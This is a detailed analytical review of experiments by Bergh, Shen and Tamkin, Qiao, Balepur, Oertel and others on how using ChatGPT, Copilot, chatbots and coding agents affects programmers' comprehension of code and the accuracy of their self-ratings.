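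In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) measured both memory and felt ownership. They gave 55 computer science students at an Australian university 30 minutes for three short C exercises. Of these students, 29 used ChatGPT with GPT-4.5 and 26 used Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT users considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for the Google users. The ChatGPT users' programs scored higher, at 89% against 69%.

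The students then answered ten open questions about the exercises without seeing their code. Some questions were about general programming ideas and others were about details of the student's own solution. ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. When the students answered the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap did not grow measurably, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less during the exercises rather than forgotten more quickly afterward. Answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember the answers.

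The difference was especially clear when students had to write out a line of their own code. Immediately after the exercises, 85% of the students who worked without ChatGPT could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those who used it. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, and 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Like other recall tests, this one may understate what the students understood.

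ChatGPT users spent an average of 16 minutes on the exercises and the others spent 24, which could explain some or all of the gap. Bergh and colleagues chose not to adjust for time because ChatGPT caused the difference. That is the right choice for estimating the total effect of having ChatGPT, but it leaves open whether the students remembered less because they thought less or because they finished sooner. The averages also combine 15 ChatGPT users who pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution with 14 who wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it.

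The wider evidence on memory is mixed. Bergh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI help improved the work of beginners learning Python but did not significantly affect what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

### Learning a new library

A programmer can understand a finished program without learning much that she could use in the next one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what developers learned about Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes AI models, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Most of the 52 participants were professional or freelance programmers, and none had used Trio before.

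Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web. All of them then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It covered reading code, finding errors and the concepts behind Trio, but not writing code.

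The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although it is about 15% of the total. The gap is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, which is large for such a short session. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

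The groups differed most on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some of these errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required understanding how it works. Shen and Tamkin therefore suggest that people learned partly by dealing with errors on their own.

From the screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six patterns of use:

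| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
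| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The differences are striking, but the groups are tiny, and the highest average comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, and might have done better on the quiz however they had worked on the tasks. The table is a good source of hypotheses for an experiment that assigns people a way of using the assistant, but it does not show that switching patterns would raise anyone's score.

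Retyping the assistant's code did not seem to improve quiz scores. Shen and Tamkin saw no notable difference in scores between the nine participants who pasted the code in and the nine who copied it out by hand.

Both groups rated how much they had learned on a 7-point scale, and the group without AI, which scored higher on the quiz, also gave higher ratings. But participants filled in this survey after the quiz. Its 14 questions about Trio had just given them evidence of what they did not know, and they might have rated their learning higher before seeing the questions. The AI group found the tasks easier than the other group did, while both found the quiz about equally hard. If people take ease as a sign of understanding, a survey before the quiz would have been more likely to detect it.

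The ratings could not show overconfidence, since they were not predictions of a quiz score. The AI users' written comments suggest that some knew what they had missed. One felt the assistant had made them "lazy", and another wrote that there were "still a lot of gaps in my understanding".

One participant criticised the time limit, writing that it had changed how they worked and left too little time to build a mental model of the Trio library. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee of $150, so participants had little reason to study Trio beyond what the tasks required. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that developers who needed the library for their jobs would have had a stronger incentive to learn it. They also note that skills develop over months rather than an hour, that a quiz is only one way to measure them, and that the experiment did not compare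 AI assistance with help from another person.

Some of these limits could make the loss look larger than it would be at work, where a developer can return to the code the next day. The choice of tool may have made it look smaller. Shen and Tamkin expect a coding agent to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people can use an agent with even less involvement, but they did not test this.

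### Somebody else's codebase

Programmers often work on large programs that other people wrote. Qiao, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, found no significant difference in understanding between such work done with AI and without it. "Brownfield" programming means changing an existing codebase. In the study, 18 graduate students each added two features to part of a sports-analytics website, which had 3,818 lines of code. They added the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot. The paper doesn't name the model Copilot used.

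The students' code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests with Copilot and 3.9 without it. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the codebase, such as which files a developer would need to change to add a new error message, or which function to inspect for a particular bug. They scored 55% with Copilot and 61% without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.42).

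This is weak evidence that Copilot made no difference. The scores fell by about as much as the average 6-point drop in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment, and an experiment with 18 people is likely to miss an effect that small. All the students used Copilot second. Their earlier time in the codebase should have raised their scores and could have hidden a loss, although tiredness could have lowered them. They worked unsupervised, and the researchers excluded eight of the 26 volunteers for not following the procedure or not using the timer correctly.

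*Faster but Not Wiser*, the Copilot paper mentioned earlier, appears to describe the same experiment or a close successor, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

Of the 17 students who answered a survey question about whether Copilot had helped them understand the codebase better, only six believed it had. Several others said they had used it to generate code, not to learn. The correlation between tests passed and comprehension was 0.35 without Copilot and −0.25 with it, and neither was statistically significant.

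The four experiments disagree less than they first seem to, because their questions concerned different things:

| Experiment | AI tool | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Copilot and any other tool | One's own code, while looking at it | 6 points lower with AI on average |
| Bergh and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-4.5 | One's own exercises, from memory | 12 points lower at once, 13 after 48 hours |
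| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant with GPT-4o | A library new to everyone | About 15 points lower |
| Qiao and colleagues | Copilot | A codebase written by others | About 6 points lower, not significant |

People who write a program without AI have to decide what each part should do, and questions about their code test their knowledge of those decisions. An AI tool can make many of those decisions for its users. The users can recover some of what they missed by reading the code during the test, which may be why the loss was smaller when they could see the code. Reading their program helps less with questions about a new library, because the quiz covers how the library behaves in cases that may never have come up in their program.

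In an existing codebase, participants have not written most of the code, with or without Copilot, so they have to learn about it by reading. Qiao and colleagues found that the students spent 31% of their time looking at code without Copilot and 26% with it, a difference that was not significant. With Copilot, the time they spent writing code fell from 28% to 16%, and the time they spent looking things up on the web fell from 14% to 1%. If writing a new feature and searching the web teach people little about the surrounding code, doing less of both would reduce their understanding of it only slightly.

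This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it. The experiments also differed in participants, time limits and question difficulty. A larger version of Qiao and colleagues' experiment might well find a loss. A proper test would have the same people use an unfamiliar library to extend an existing program, then answer questions about their additions, the library and the rest of the program.

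Coding agents might also produce a different pattern. The models named in these experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, are older than the ones programmers now use, and participants used them through a chat window. Martin-Lopez and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to agents. They add that if agents take over debugging and maintenance as well, a programmer may need a higher-level understanding that questions about individual lines do not test.

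None of the four experiments had people rate their understanding of the code before testing them on it. They show that a programmer should often rate her understanding somewhat lower after AI assistance, especially for what she can do without looking at the code, but they don't show whether she does. The website experiment by Balepur and colleagues and the planted-error experiment by Oertel and colleagues collected both ratings and test results from the same people.

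## Students' self-ratings after building a website with an agent or a chatbot

Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students rate their understanding of code they had just produced, then tested them on it. Students who had used a coding agent rated their understanding lower and scored lower than students who had used a chatbot. Across both groups, students with higher ratings tended to have higher scores.

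The students built a browser game called Zic-Zac-Zoe, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Player A places two symbols, then player B places two, and the first to get five in a row across or down wins. Diagonals don't count. The page also had to show whose turn it was, announce the result and be centred horizontally in the window. Students worked from starter files that used HTML for the page's content, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for its behaviour.

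The 27 students with the agent described what they wanted, and the agent edited their files. The other 27 used a chatbot based on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It was instructed to explain syntax with at most three lines of example code, and to refuse requests to write any part of the game or look for errors in code that a student pasted in. Five students tried to get it to break these rules.

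An ordinary chatbot writes whole functions on request, but the one in this experiment was closer to a reference manual that answers questions. The experiment therefore compares delegating the code to an agent with mostly writing it by hand. The difference between an agent and a chatbot such as ChatGPT could be much smaller.

### What the students knew about their code

After the students submitted their games, another model, GPT-5.2, wrote 12 questions from each student's own files, three of each type:

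| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% | about 50% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% | 50% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% | 25% |
| What would happen if this were changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% | 25% |

Weighting the four types equally gives an average of about 67% with the agent and 84% with the chatbot. The gap was widest, 64% against 95%, for questions about JavaScript, which contains the rules of the game.

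The largest difference between the groups was in recognising their own snippets. The two versions in a typical pair did the same job, but one went through the board row by row and worked out each square's place in a list, while the other went through the list and worked out each square's row and column. Assuming students guessed whenever they didn't recognise their snippet, the agent group recognised about 19% of theirs and the chatbot group 92%. The agent group's share of correct answers is hard to distinguish from guessing, since its 95% confidence interval, about 49% to 69%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

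This type of question tests recall, so it measures memory more than understanding. The wrong options may also have been easier for the chatbot group to spot. A model wrote them, and although it had instructions to copy the student's style, its snippets may stand out more beside handwritten code than beside code written by an agent.

Students who had used the agent got 63% of the questions about the code's purpose right, 23 percentage points lower than the others. This result is more worrying because students could see the code and did not have to remember it. For example, students were asked what the function that draws the board was for. The answer was that it keeps the displayed board in line with the stored state of the game.

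Part of that gap may reflect general knowledge of web programming. For example, one purpose question asked how a CSS rule determines which elements it applies to. Anyone who knows CSS can answer that about any website, and the chatbot group had spent the session looking up and writing this kind of code. All the students took a general quiz on web programming before the task but not after it, so the experiment cannot separate what they learned about the languages from what they learned about their own game.

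Predicting the effect of a change was the only skill that using an agent did not seem to reduce, but the estimate is imprecise because each student answered only three questions on it. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 18 points with the agent to a gain of about 16, so the loss could be nearly as large as the one for purpose.

Students can draw heavily on general knowledge and the snippet on the screen to answer questions about how code behaves, so the safest reading is that agent users could still reason about the behaviour of code in front of them. In their paper's summary of the experiment, Oertel and colleagues report a loss only on recall and purpose questions.

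An earlier trial gives some support to the idea that people who use agents know their website better than its code. *VibeJam* (2026), which describes the software that Balepur and colleagues adapted for their experiment, also reports a trial of automatically generated questions. People who had built websites with an agent were right 87.5% of the time about which features their site had, but only 62.5% of the time about which JavaScript functions it contained. Guessing would have given 50%. The trial used only 27 questions and had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the agent caused the difference.

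The two groups had also finished different amounts of work, which could have favoured the chatbot group. GPT-5.2 was told to skip a purpose or change question if the student had not attempted the relevant feature. A chatbot user with an unfinished game could therefore avoid questions about the missing parts, while an agent user with a complete game had to answer them all. However, completeness had little relation to comprehension once the researchers accounted for the tool and the students' background knowledge, so it probably does not explain the whole gap.

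### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had to extend their games without the agent. They coloured the two players' symbols red and blue, added a way to win by taking all four corners, and built a button that reset the game without reloading the page. Only 16% had expected to have to extend their code.

The two groups had similar extension scores. The researchers estimated that using the agent raised scores by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −16 to 24. They attributed the similarity to two effects that cancelled out. Agent users started with more complete games, which raised their scores by about 18 points, but understood those games less well, which lowered their scores by about 20.

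This account is plausible but less well supported than the comparison between tools, because the researchers controlled who used the agent but not how well students understood their code. Students with high comprehension scores may have extended their games better because they were more careful or more motivated, traits that the quiz on web programming would not fully measure.

The similar scores matter for judging self-ratings, because a student who used the agent could be right both that she understood her code less well than a chatbot user did and that she could extend it equally well.

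### How the students rated themselves

The questionnaire appears before the quiz in the paper's walk-through of the study screens, so the students seem to have rated themselves before seeing any questions about their code. This is an advantage over Shen and Tamkin's survey, which came after their quiz.

Students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The chatbot group averaged 4.2 for "I understand how my code works" and 3.2 for being able to extend it easily without AI tools, for example by adding new game rules, interface components or styles. The one-point gap suggests that students were not simply reporting how well the session had gone.

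The agent group rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group did, though they found their tool more helpful and less mentally demanding. If people take ease as a sign of understanding, the agent group should have been more prone than the chatbot group to overrate themselves. The questionnaire also began by asking students which requirements they had completed, which would have reminded many agent users of their success. Ease may still have raised their ratings somewhat, but not enough to hide the difference between the groups.

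The agent users might have reached their lower ratings in two ways. A student may try to recall how the game detects a win, find that she can't, and lower her rating. Or she may reason that she probably doesn't understand the code well because an agent wrote it. One agent user wrote, "I didn't have to think at all," which a student can know without checking whether she understands any particular function. Either kind of judgment would lower the group's average, but only the first would help a student find the parts of the code she needs to study.

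### Whether the ratings predicted the scores

In an appendix, Balepur and colleagues report two regressions, each fitting a straight line to ratings and results. They first rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, like the scores.

| Rating | Result | Coefficient (95% interval) | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the code | Comprehension score | 0.467 (0.286 to 0.648) | 0.327 |
| Could easily extend it | Extension score | 0.694 (0.328 to 1.060) | 0.203 |

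The coefficient is the slope of the line, so its meaning depends on which variable predicts the other. The paper does not state which, but in the second regression the ratings must predict the extension scores. The scores varied so widely that, if they predicted the ratings instead, the ratings would have to vary more than a scale from 0 to 1 allows. The first regression presumably has the same form.

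If the ratings were rescaled so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1, each step on the scale equals 0.25. A student who rated her understanding one step higher than another student did would then be expected to score about 12 percentage points higher on the quiz (95% interval about 7 to 16), or between one and two more questions out of 12. One step on the rating for extending the code corresponds to about 17 points on the extension task (interval about 8 to 26).

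These differences are useful, but individual students could fall far from the line. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in scores that the ratings account for, with a small correction for sample size. The values in the table imply correlations of about 0.58 for understanding and 0.47 for extending. Knowing each student's rating would reduce the typical error in guessing their quiz score by only about a fifth, and in guessing their extension task score by about an eighth.

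The regressions don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that students could generally predict their performance, partly because both regressions combine agent and chatbot users. Suppose every agent user had given a rating of 3 and scored 67%, while every chatbot user had given a 4 and scored 84%. The ratings would predict the scores perfectly, but they wouldn't show that any student knew more than which tool they had used.

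The real ratings varied within the groups, so the tool is unlikely to explain the whole relation. If the groups' average ratings were a full point apart and individual ratings typically varied by about a point around those averages, the difference between tools alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25, less than half of the 0.58 observed. Running the regression separately for each group would test this directly, although the margins of error would be wide with 27 students per group.

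General skill could explain some of the rest, because it can raise both ratings and scores. Students who did better on the web programming quiz before the task also tended to understand their code better afterward, and the regressions do not adjust for this.

These 1-to-5 ratings also can't show whether the students were overconfident, because the result depends on the mix of quiz questions. The chatbot group's average rating of 4.2 is 84% of the maximum, and its average quiz score was also about 84%. But the group scored 75% on questions about changes and 96% on snippet questions, so the same rating would have looked overconfident if the quiz had contained only questions about changes, and underconfident if it had contained only snippet questions.

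The regressions suggest that the self-ratings rank students by actual understanding with moderate accuracy. A teacher could use the ratings to decide whom to question first, but they are not accurate enough to justify excusing anyone from questioning.

### Prompting and reviewing habits

Balepur and colleagues also sorted the agent users' 152 prompts into types, mostly with the help of a model whose labels matched a researcher's in 94% of the cases checked. They also recorded how these students handled the agent's edits. A student could have more than one habit, so the groups in this table overlap.

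| Habit | Students | Average comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the task's requirements into the prompt | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Named specific code in the prompt | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| Asked the agent to fix its mistakes | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Sent a new prompt without reviewing the edits | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
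| Accepted all the edits at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |
| Rejected or rewrote edits | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |

Students who named specific code in their prompts understood their games better than most. For example, one told the agent which message to put in which element and under which heading. Copying appeared in 79% of prompts, and 25 of the 27 students did it, so the average comprehension of students who copied is close to that of the whole group. The paper describes copying as the habit with the lowest comprehension, but in its own figures, students who asked for explanations had slightly lower comprehension.

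That last result contrasts with Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which people who asked the assistant questions about its code did well on the quiz. Both findings are based on only a few people. Students may ask for an explanation because they are curious or because they are lost, and the student study's example, "First, explain the whole project", is a very broad request that may not lead to close reading.

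The seven students who accepted edits one file at a time had the highest comprehension scores of any habit group, but also the most background knowledge. A regression that adjusted for background scores predicted that a student who accepted every edit without review would score about 33 points lower than one who accepted each file separately. Students may have accepted files without reading them, and they chose their own habits, so the regression cannot show that changing habits would help. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

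The agent's code may itself have been harder to become familiar with. JavaScript files averaged 125 lines in the agent group and 83 in the chatbot group, mainly because agent users had completed more of the game. Within the agent group, students with shorter files and a smaller proportion of comments had higher comprehension scores. Still, several students said the comments made the game easier to extend. One explained that they showed where to add features, but that not having reviewed the code made it "much harder to understand everything".

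The researchers treat all these patterns as exploratory because they come from only 27 people. They did not test whether the students' habits affected the accuracy of their self-ratings. A student who reviews every file might judge her understanding more accurately because she has seen how much she can follow, or she might overrate it because the code has become familiar.

### Preferring the agent anyway

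Students recognised that they understood less with the agent, but both groups still preferred it to the chatbot for future tasks. Most students' first choice was to have the option of switching between the two. In the chatbot group, the average preference on a scale of 1 to 5 was 4.1 for switching, 3.9 for the agent, 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for no AI.

These preferences partly reflect how restricted the chatbot was, but they also depend on what students wanted from the work. One student wished the agent had "made me understand where code is supposed to go", while another saw no point in learning it "when the AI can build it out for you". A third rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". A more accurate self-rating would probably have changed little for that student, who already expected the harm and accepted it.

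## Self-ratings compared with finding planted errors

In the website experiment, each student used only one tool, so nobody rated both kinds of code. Oertel and colleagues had each participant write one program alone and produce another with an AI chat. Each participant rated both programs and then searched both for errors.

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The experiment had three tasks, each calling for one Java method, a named block of code that does one job. One method removed the line break from the end of a text, another turned a percentage into a grade, and the third calculated an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each participant wrote one method alone, produced another with the chat and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which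 task fell under which condition.

Participants learned whether they would have the chat only after reading the task description, so they had little reason to read it less carefully in the hope of getting help. The researchers also didn't mention the error search in advance, because people who expect a test might study their code more than usual. They told participants that the study concerned code quality, efficiency and how developers work with AI.

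The chat ran Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on the researchers' own computers with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model could solve all three tasks if it had enough context. Given only the description of the grade task, it failed on the first attempt all ten times, so participants could not just paste in that description and submit the answer.

When participants thought a method was finished, the experimenter ran a set of tests on it. If a test failed, participants got an example of the expected result and tried again. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well they understood each task description and each of their two solutions, and gave reasons. They already knew that both solutions had passed, which may have raised both ratings. They did not yet know about the error search, so it could not have influenced the ratings.

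For the search, the experimenter planted four errors in each participant's two programs and five in a prepared solution to the task they had only read about. The difference in number kept participants from stopping once they had found the number they expected. This made-up example, a simplified solution to the line-break task, shows the kind of change involved:

```java
static String removeLineBreak(String text) {
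    if (text.endsWith("\n")) {
        return text.substring(0, text.length() - 2);  // originally - 1
    }
    return text;
}
```

The method should return everything except the final line break. Because it now cuts off two characters, "Hello" followed by a line break becomes "Hell", and a text containing only a line break crashes the program. Participants saw the task description and the changed code, without the comment that points out the error here, and they could not run anything. Someone who had typed the original might remember that the number was 1, but anyone else would have to work out that a line break counts as one character in this code.

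### How well people found the errors

| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked places that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

By this test, participants understood the AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. The gap between self-written and AI-assisted code was 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra missed error for every three people. Participants also took half a minute longer to search the AI-assisted code. But they had finished the programming faster with the chat, in 14 and a half minutes on average compared with nearly 25.

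The time per error is the length of a participant's search divided by the number of errors found. The plain averages were 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds, but a few very slow searches pulled them up. The researchers therefore modelled the logarithm of the time, which gives such cases less weight, and adjusted for the task, the order and the participant's experience. In this model, people needed 21.7% less time per error in their own code than in AI-assisted code (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% less to 38% less, so the experiment supports the direction of the difference better than its size. Unseen code took about 2.7 times as long per error as self-written code. (One sentence in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round.)

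A single figure that combines speed and success can reward quitting early. Someone who finds two errors in 40 seconds and gives up scores 20 seconds per error, which is better than the 30 seconds per error of someone who finds all four in two minutes. Here the share of errors found supports the same conclusion as the time, so quitting early does not explain the result. Arvan and colleagues provide some support for using time as a measure. They found that it tracked experts' judgments of difficulty better than correctness did, though they did not test searching for errors.

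A more serious complication is that participants often relied on memory. They said they had found 59.3% of the errors they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. A person can notice that a number has changed without knowing what it does. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have measured recall rather than comprehension, but argue that both help a developer who returns to the code. That is fair for code written minutes earlier, but the advantage of having written it might be smaller after a month, when much of the memory will have faded.

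### How people rated the two programs

Thirty-three participants gave usable ratings. The median rating was 5 for both the self-written and the AI-assisted code. Eighteen participants rated the two equally, 12 rated their self-written code higher, and 3 rated the AI-assisted code higher.

More than half of the participants reported no difference, although the group as a whole did worse on AI-assisted code. Of the 15 who did report a difference, 12 said they understood their own code better and 3 said the reverse. The paper gives no significance test for this imbalance. If each direction were equally likely, 15 people would split at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time (sign test calculated here from the published counts, p ≈ 0.035). The ratings as a group therefore lean the same way as the test results.

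The equal ratings are harder to interpret, because so many people had reached the top of the scale. Of the 33, 24 gave their own code a 5 and the other nine gave it a 4. The AI-assisted code got 17 fives, 10 fours, 5 threes and a single 1. Since nobody rated their own code below 4, these totals and the split of 18, 12 and 3 are enough to work out how the two ratings paired up:

| | AI-assisted code: 5 | AI-assisted code: 4 | AI-assisted code: 3 or lower |
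|---|---|---|---|
| Own code: 5 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Own code: 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 18 equal ratings were a 5, the top of the scale, for both programs. Because of this ceiling effect, the ratings don't show whether someone felt she understood both methods equally well, or understood the AI-assisted one thoroughly and her own a little better. Some may have been right to see no difference, since a single short method is easy to understand fully.

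The ceiling applies to both programs, so it can hide differences but would not by itself produce a split of 12 to 3. It does make the medians nearly useless. The averages, again calculated from the counts, are 4.73 for self-written code and 4.27 for AI-assisted code. Participants rated their understanding of the task descriptions at 4.18 on average in both conditions, so poorer understanding of the task does not seem to explain the lower ratings for AI-assisted code.

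Like other 1-to-5 ratings, these can't show whether the participants were overconfident. The researchers could have asked them to predict how many errors they would find, but that would have revealed the upcoming search.

### Whether higher ratings went with better results

Agreement between two group averages is weak evidence about individuals. The 12 people who rated their own code higher may not be the ones who searched it more successfully, and the paper does not report whether they were. Its evidence about individuals comes from a second model, which used the 66 ratings (two from each person) to predict the time per error. Each additional point of self-rated understanding was associated with 19.6% less time per error (p = 0.041). On this estimate, someone who rated their understanding of a program 5 would need about 35% less time per error than a similar person who rated theirs 3.

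This model controlled for whether people had used AI for the program, which the regressions in the website experiment did not. It also controlled for participants' ratings of their general programming skill, so the result isn't explained only by confident, skilled people doing well at everything.

Participants' ratings of their general programming skill still predicted the time they took to find each error better than their ratings of how well they understood the code. A one-point higher skill rating was associated with 34% less time per error. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the task description had no detectable relation to the time.

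In this second model, the difference between self-written and AI-assisted code was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was 15% less time per error for self-written code, with an interval from 37% less to 14% more. The researchers give two likely reasons. First, they had to leave out the unseen code because nobody had rated a solution for it, and having fewer observations makes every estimate less certain. Second, the ratings carry some of the same information as the condition. People tended to rate AI-assisted code lower, and lower ratings went with slower searches, so the condition adds less information once the model includes the ratings.

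Self-ratings were 0.45 points lower on average for AI-assisted code. At 19.6% per point, that corresponds roughly to a 9% difference in time per error. The estimated advantage of self-written code shrank by about that much between the two models, from 21.7% to 15%. The models differ in other ways, so the match may be partly luck, but it is consistent with the ratings reflecting only part of the loss of understanding. After accounting for the ratings, the estimate is still above zero and its interval includes the whole of the original effect, so the results don't show that using AI made no further difference.

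The 19.6% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from about 1% to 35%. The researchers also simplified the model by dropping variables that did not seem to matter, a choice that can move a p-value of 0.041 to either side of 0.05. The ratings vary little because 60 of the 66 are at or near the ceiling, at 4 or 5. The lone rating of 1 supplies about a third of the variation, measured by squared distance from the average and calculated from the counts. If that participant searched slowly for some unrelated reason, much of the relation could be due to them. The paper does not report rerunning the model without that participant, which would be a simple check.

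So the evidence for ranking accuracy is in the same direction as in the website experiment, but weaker. Oertel and colleagues write that participants' self-reflection was "generally aligned" with measured comprehension, which is a reasonable description of the trend's direction. But it doesn't mean that a particular developer who gives an AI-written method a 5 can count on understanding it.

### Why the closing interviews sounded different

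After the search, the experimenter told each participant which errors they had found and missed, and revealed the real purpose of the study. The experimenter then asked whether using generative AI influences how well they understand code. All of the participants whose interviews the researchers analysed agreed that they generally don't understand generated code as well as code they have written. Nine said that their understanding of generated code is usually weak and that it feels more like unknown code. Three were sure that no amount of effort would let them understand it as well as their own.

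Less than two hours earlier, only 12 of the 33 had rated their own code higher. The difference may be partly due to people starting out too confident and correcting themselves once they had to think about it, but so much else had changed between the two questions that the interviews can't show whether this happened.

The test, in which participants searched both programs for errors, gave them information they had lacked when they rated themselves. They then heard their results. Two said they had felt reluctant during the search because they couldn't remember code they had copied from the chat. Five believed they had learned where to look from mistakes they had made while programming.

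Research on other subjects shows that such experience can improve self-assessment. Pearl, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults' ability to metacognitively monitor their own performance*, had 685 people estimate how many fraction problems they would get right, and estimate again after solving them. The later estimates were more accurate. People in that experiment tended to underrate themselves, so the improvement did not come from lowering their estimates. *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing* describes the more familiar pattern, in which people who took an ordinary multiple-choice test overestimated their results beforehand and were accurate or underconfident afterward. If something similar happened here, taking the test corrected the self-ratings, and a developer who only paused to reflect might not get the same benefit.

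The closing question was also more general. The early ratings concerned one short method that the participant had just seen pass its tests, while the closing question covered all generated code, including much larger programs outside the study. A participant could therefore give the short method a 5 and later report a weaker grasp of generated code in general without having changed their mind. Three participants said much the same, reporting that they saw little or no difference for tasks this small but expected one as tasks grew.

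People can also use different evidence to answer general questions. In *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, students were equally confident in their answers to individual questions with and without a "none of the above" option, when that option was wrong. But they gave lower ratings to questions with the option when asked how confident they were about each type overall. The article suggests that people judge single answers by what they can recall, and whole categories by general beliefs about what makes questions hard. "I understand code less well when an AI wrote it" is a general belief of this kind. It may be correct, but a person can hold it without having examined any particular program.

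Such a belief can be mistaken. One participant said that human-written code is usually easier for them and gave as an example the unseen program, which they had found easier than their own AI-assisted one, but a language model had written the unseen program too.

Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have suspected, especially after the search, that the experimenter was looking for a difference between self-written and AI-assisted code, and may have shaped their answers to fit. By the closing question, participants knew this was what the researchers were looking for. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Telling them that the researchers expected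 generosity raised the share who believed this was the hypothesis from 14% to 57%, but their average gift was 35 cents, against 32 cents for those told nothing, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other two experiments found no effect either.

But these participants were anonymous and online, while Oertel and colleagues' participants were talking to the person who had run their session. Woodley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, mostly of in-person studies with students, which found that people shift their answers toward a hypothesis they know about by about a fifth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size might sway a few undecided people, but it is unlikely to have produced unanimity on its own.

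Judgments about code also seem easy to sway by other means. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed 43 students three Java methods, each with a made-up score for how hard it was to understand. Some students saw a score of 4 out of 10 and others saw an 8 for the same code. Those who saw the 4 rated the methods' difficulty at about 5.1 on average, and those who saw the 8 rated it at about 6.9. The two groups did equally well on questions about what the methods returned. These students were rating the code rather than their own understanding, but the result is a reason not to treat a changed opinion as a sign of changed, or newly discovered, comprehension. This caution applies to the closing interviews, because the experimenter had just explained that the study was about a possible gap in understanding.

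Finally, an interview has no maximum score, so the 14 people who had given both programs a 5 could say that they understood generated code somewhat less well.

The change of question seems the strongest of these explanations, because it accounts for the unanimity without assuming that anyone was wrong earlier, and because some participants suggested it themselves. The ceiling helps explain why the early ratings showed so little. The test probably also taught people something. To separate its effect from that of reflection, researchers would need to repeat the original question about the same two programs, once after participants had thought about the code and again after they had searched it for errors. Other researchers have since collected ratings of the same code before and after reflection, but without a search for errors.

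### Checking the code and relying on the chat

In screen recordings, Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference between how much people checked self-written and AI-assisted code. People might be expected to check AI-written code more if they know they understand it less well, especially when the AI has saved them ten minutes. The counts for self-written and AI-assisted code were 26 and 25 for running the program, and 25 and 27 for running the supplied tests. With the AI chat, changing the program's starting code to try other cases was a little less common (8 against 13), and rereading the task description was a little more common (11 against 7).

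Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described this as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self. That participant had an accurate sense of how well they knew the code, but had decided that knowing it better was not worth the time. This was reasonable in an experiment where, as far as they knew, nobody would ask about the code again.

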